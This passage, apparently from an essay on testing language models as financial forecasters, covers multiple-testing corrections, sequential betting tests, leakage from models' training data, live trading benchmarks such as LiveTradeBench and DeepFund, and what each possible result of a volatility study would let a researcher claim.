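The bluntest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of attempts. With 150 attempts, a result needs a p-value below 0.00033, and detecting an accuracy of 52% takes about 12,300 days instead of 4,900. This is too strict when the prompts are near-copies of each other, as they usually are. It is cheaper to pick a single prompt on a separate set of days and test only that one. (Picking it on days before the cutoff tends to favour whichever prompt is best at bringing back memories. This doesn't invalidate a test on new days, but it may waste it.)

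In *Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing*, Pan, Ding and Giesecke (2026) apply a correction of this kind to AI agents that invent and test their own investment rules. The pass mark in their system, SEADS, rises with the number of rules it has tried, following a formula they fixed before running it. They also argue that a good rule may be a lucky find, so researchers should test the whole search process by rerunning it at a series of past dates.

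The SEADS portfolio had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.96 before trading costs when SEADS kept searching each year, compared with 0.71 when it searched only once, at the start. But the agent was GPT-5.2, which was trained long after most of those dates, and its training data may have included information about which kinds of rule later worked. Each new search was another chance to use that information, which could explain part of the gain. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They considered an older model with a cutoff of October 2023 but rejected it, partly because it would have left only about 25 months of data from after the cutoff.

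A researcher who checks the results every week and stops at the first significant one has the same problem as one who tries many prompts. *Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) offers a solution that works as a series of bets. The researcher starts with a capital of 1 and each day stakes a fraction λ of it on the model doing better than its rival:

$$W_t = \prod_{s \le t} (1 + \lambda_s X_s)$$

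In the volatility study, X would be the rival's squared error for the day minus the model's, the same difference that goes into the Brier comparison. It lies between −1 and 1, so with λ below 1 the capital can't run out. The researcher must choose λ before seeing the day's result. If the model has no advantage, the capital isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore check the capital every day and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

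Qu and colleagues test investment rules that a language model or a simpler program proposes. Their judge scores each rule only on days after its submission, and the proposer can't alter the judge. In a simulated market where they knew which rules worked, the judge admitted no false rules, while three looser procedures admitted 0.26 to 0.85 per submission. On ten years of Chinese stock prices, with a fixed script proposing the rules, the judge admitted about 12 rules per run that fell short of the required edge, compared with 86 to 196 for the looser procedures.

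The method took about 500 trading days to admit a typical good rule, and its portfolio had a lower Sharpe ratio than one that admitted every rule. Much of the delay comes from the number of candidates. By the paper's formula, a rule with a daily rank correlation of 0.015 would take about 380 days to pass if it were the only candidate, but about 1,360 days to become the first to pass when the system allows for 2,000 candidates.

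The betting isn't essential, since a more conventional procedure did nearly as well when rules were clearly good or bad. That procedure waits 500 days and then corrects for the number of rules, and it made about 16 false admissions to the judge's 12. When many rules had small edges, it did much worse, with 41 false admissions to the judge's 10. The guarantee also requires that whoever proposes a rule knows nothing about the days that follow, which is true in live use but may not be in the paper's own tests with language models on past data.

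### What live benchmarks can and can't settle

Live tests collect each forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so it can't be in the model's training data. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) asks models to forecast economic statistics before each official release. Several benchmarks test trading the same way.

In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) let 21 models manage portfolios of 15 American stocks and funds for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. All the models made between 1.8% and 6.3%. Their Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.60 to 2.64, but over 50 days the standard error of a single ratio is about 2.2. The models also traded contracts on Polymarket, a site for betting on events. GPT-4.1, which had the best return on stocks, lost a third of its money there, and the models' Sharpe ratios in the two markets were almost uncorrelated. Yu and colleagues conclude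 that each market needs its own strategy, but we would also see almost no correlation if the rankings were mostly luck.

They also tested whether the models were guessing, by recalculating the returns as if each decision had taken effect some days late. A delay shouldn't lower the returns from random decisions. On stocks, a two-day delay raised the return by 0.03%, which is almost no evidence of good timing. Longer delays did lower returns, but the printed formula drops days from both ends of the period. With a 16-day delay, it compares 18 days of trading with 50, and in a rising market any portfolio would look worse over the shorter period. A delay test would still be useful in the volatility study, where the researcher could give the model a week-old snapshot and score it on the same days as before.

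Some live tests are even shorter. *PortBench* (2026) ran six models for 12 trading days in July 2026, which is long enough to show that the software works but not that a model has found a predictive signal.

DeepFund, another benchmark, tests each model only on dates after its own cutoff. Zhu and colleagues object that the usable period shrinks with every new release and that models with different cutoffs aren't tested on the same days. Wang adds that nobody can repeat a live test, so a model released next year can never trade live on the days that today's leaderboard covers. Repetition matters because chance affects the model's decisions as well as the market. In Wang's backtests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

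The volatility study needs no portfolio, so it avoids some of this, though not the wait. Researchers can give every model the same snapshot on the same morning, as many times as they like, and score each answer by the evening.

### What each result would allow the researcher to claim

"New days" here means days after both the training cutoff and the publication of the plan.

| Result | Strongest claim it permits |
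|---|---|
| The model describes the snapshot correctly, but its probabilities do no better than saying 50% | It can read option data |
| It beats 50% on days before the cutoff but not on new days | None about forecasting; memory is a possible explanation |
| It doesn't beat 50% on new days, and it also missed the planted signal | None; the study couldn't have detected an effect of that size |
| It doesn't beat 50% on new days, but it found the planted signal in as many synthetic days | If these snapshots contain a signal the model can use, it is probably weaker than the planted one |
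| It beats 50% on new days, but swapping the gamma figures makes no difference | It forecasts volatility from something other than dealers' positions |
| It beats 50% on new days, but not the regression | The snapshot contains a signal, and nobody needs a language model to use it |
| It beats the regression only with the name and date restored | It makes good use of context, such as the calendar, but not of the anonymised numbers alone |
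| It beats the regression on new days and passes every control | It found information about SPY's next-day volatility that the regression missed, in this period |
| Another team gets the same result with other assets and later days | Models of this kind can extract a predictive signal from anonymised snapshots |
| The forecasts also make money after costs, at prices available when the model answered | The signal was worth trading during the test |
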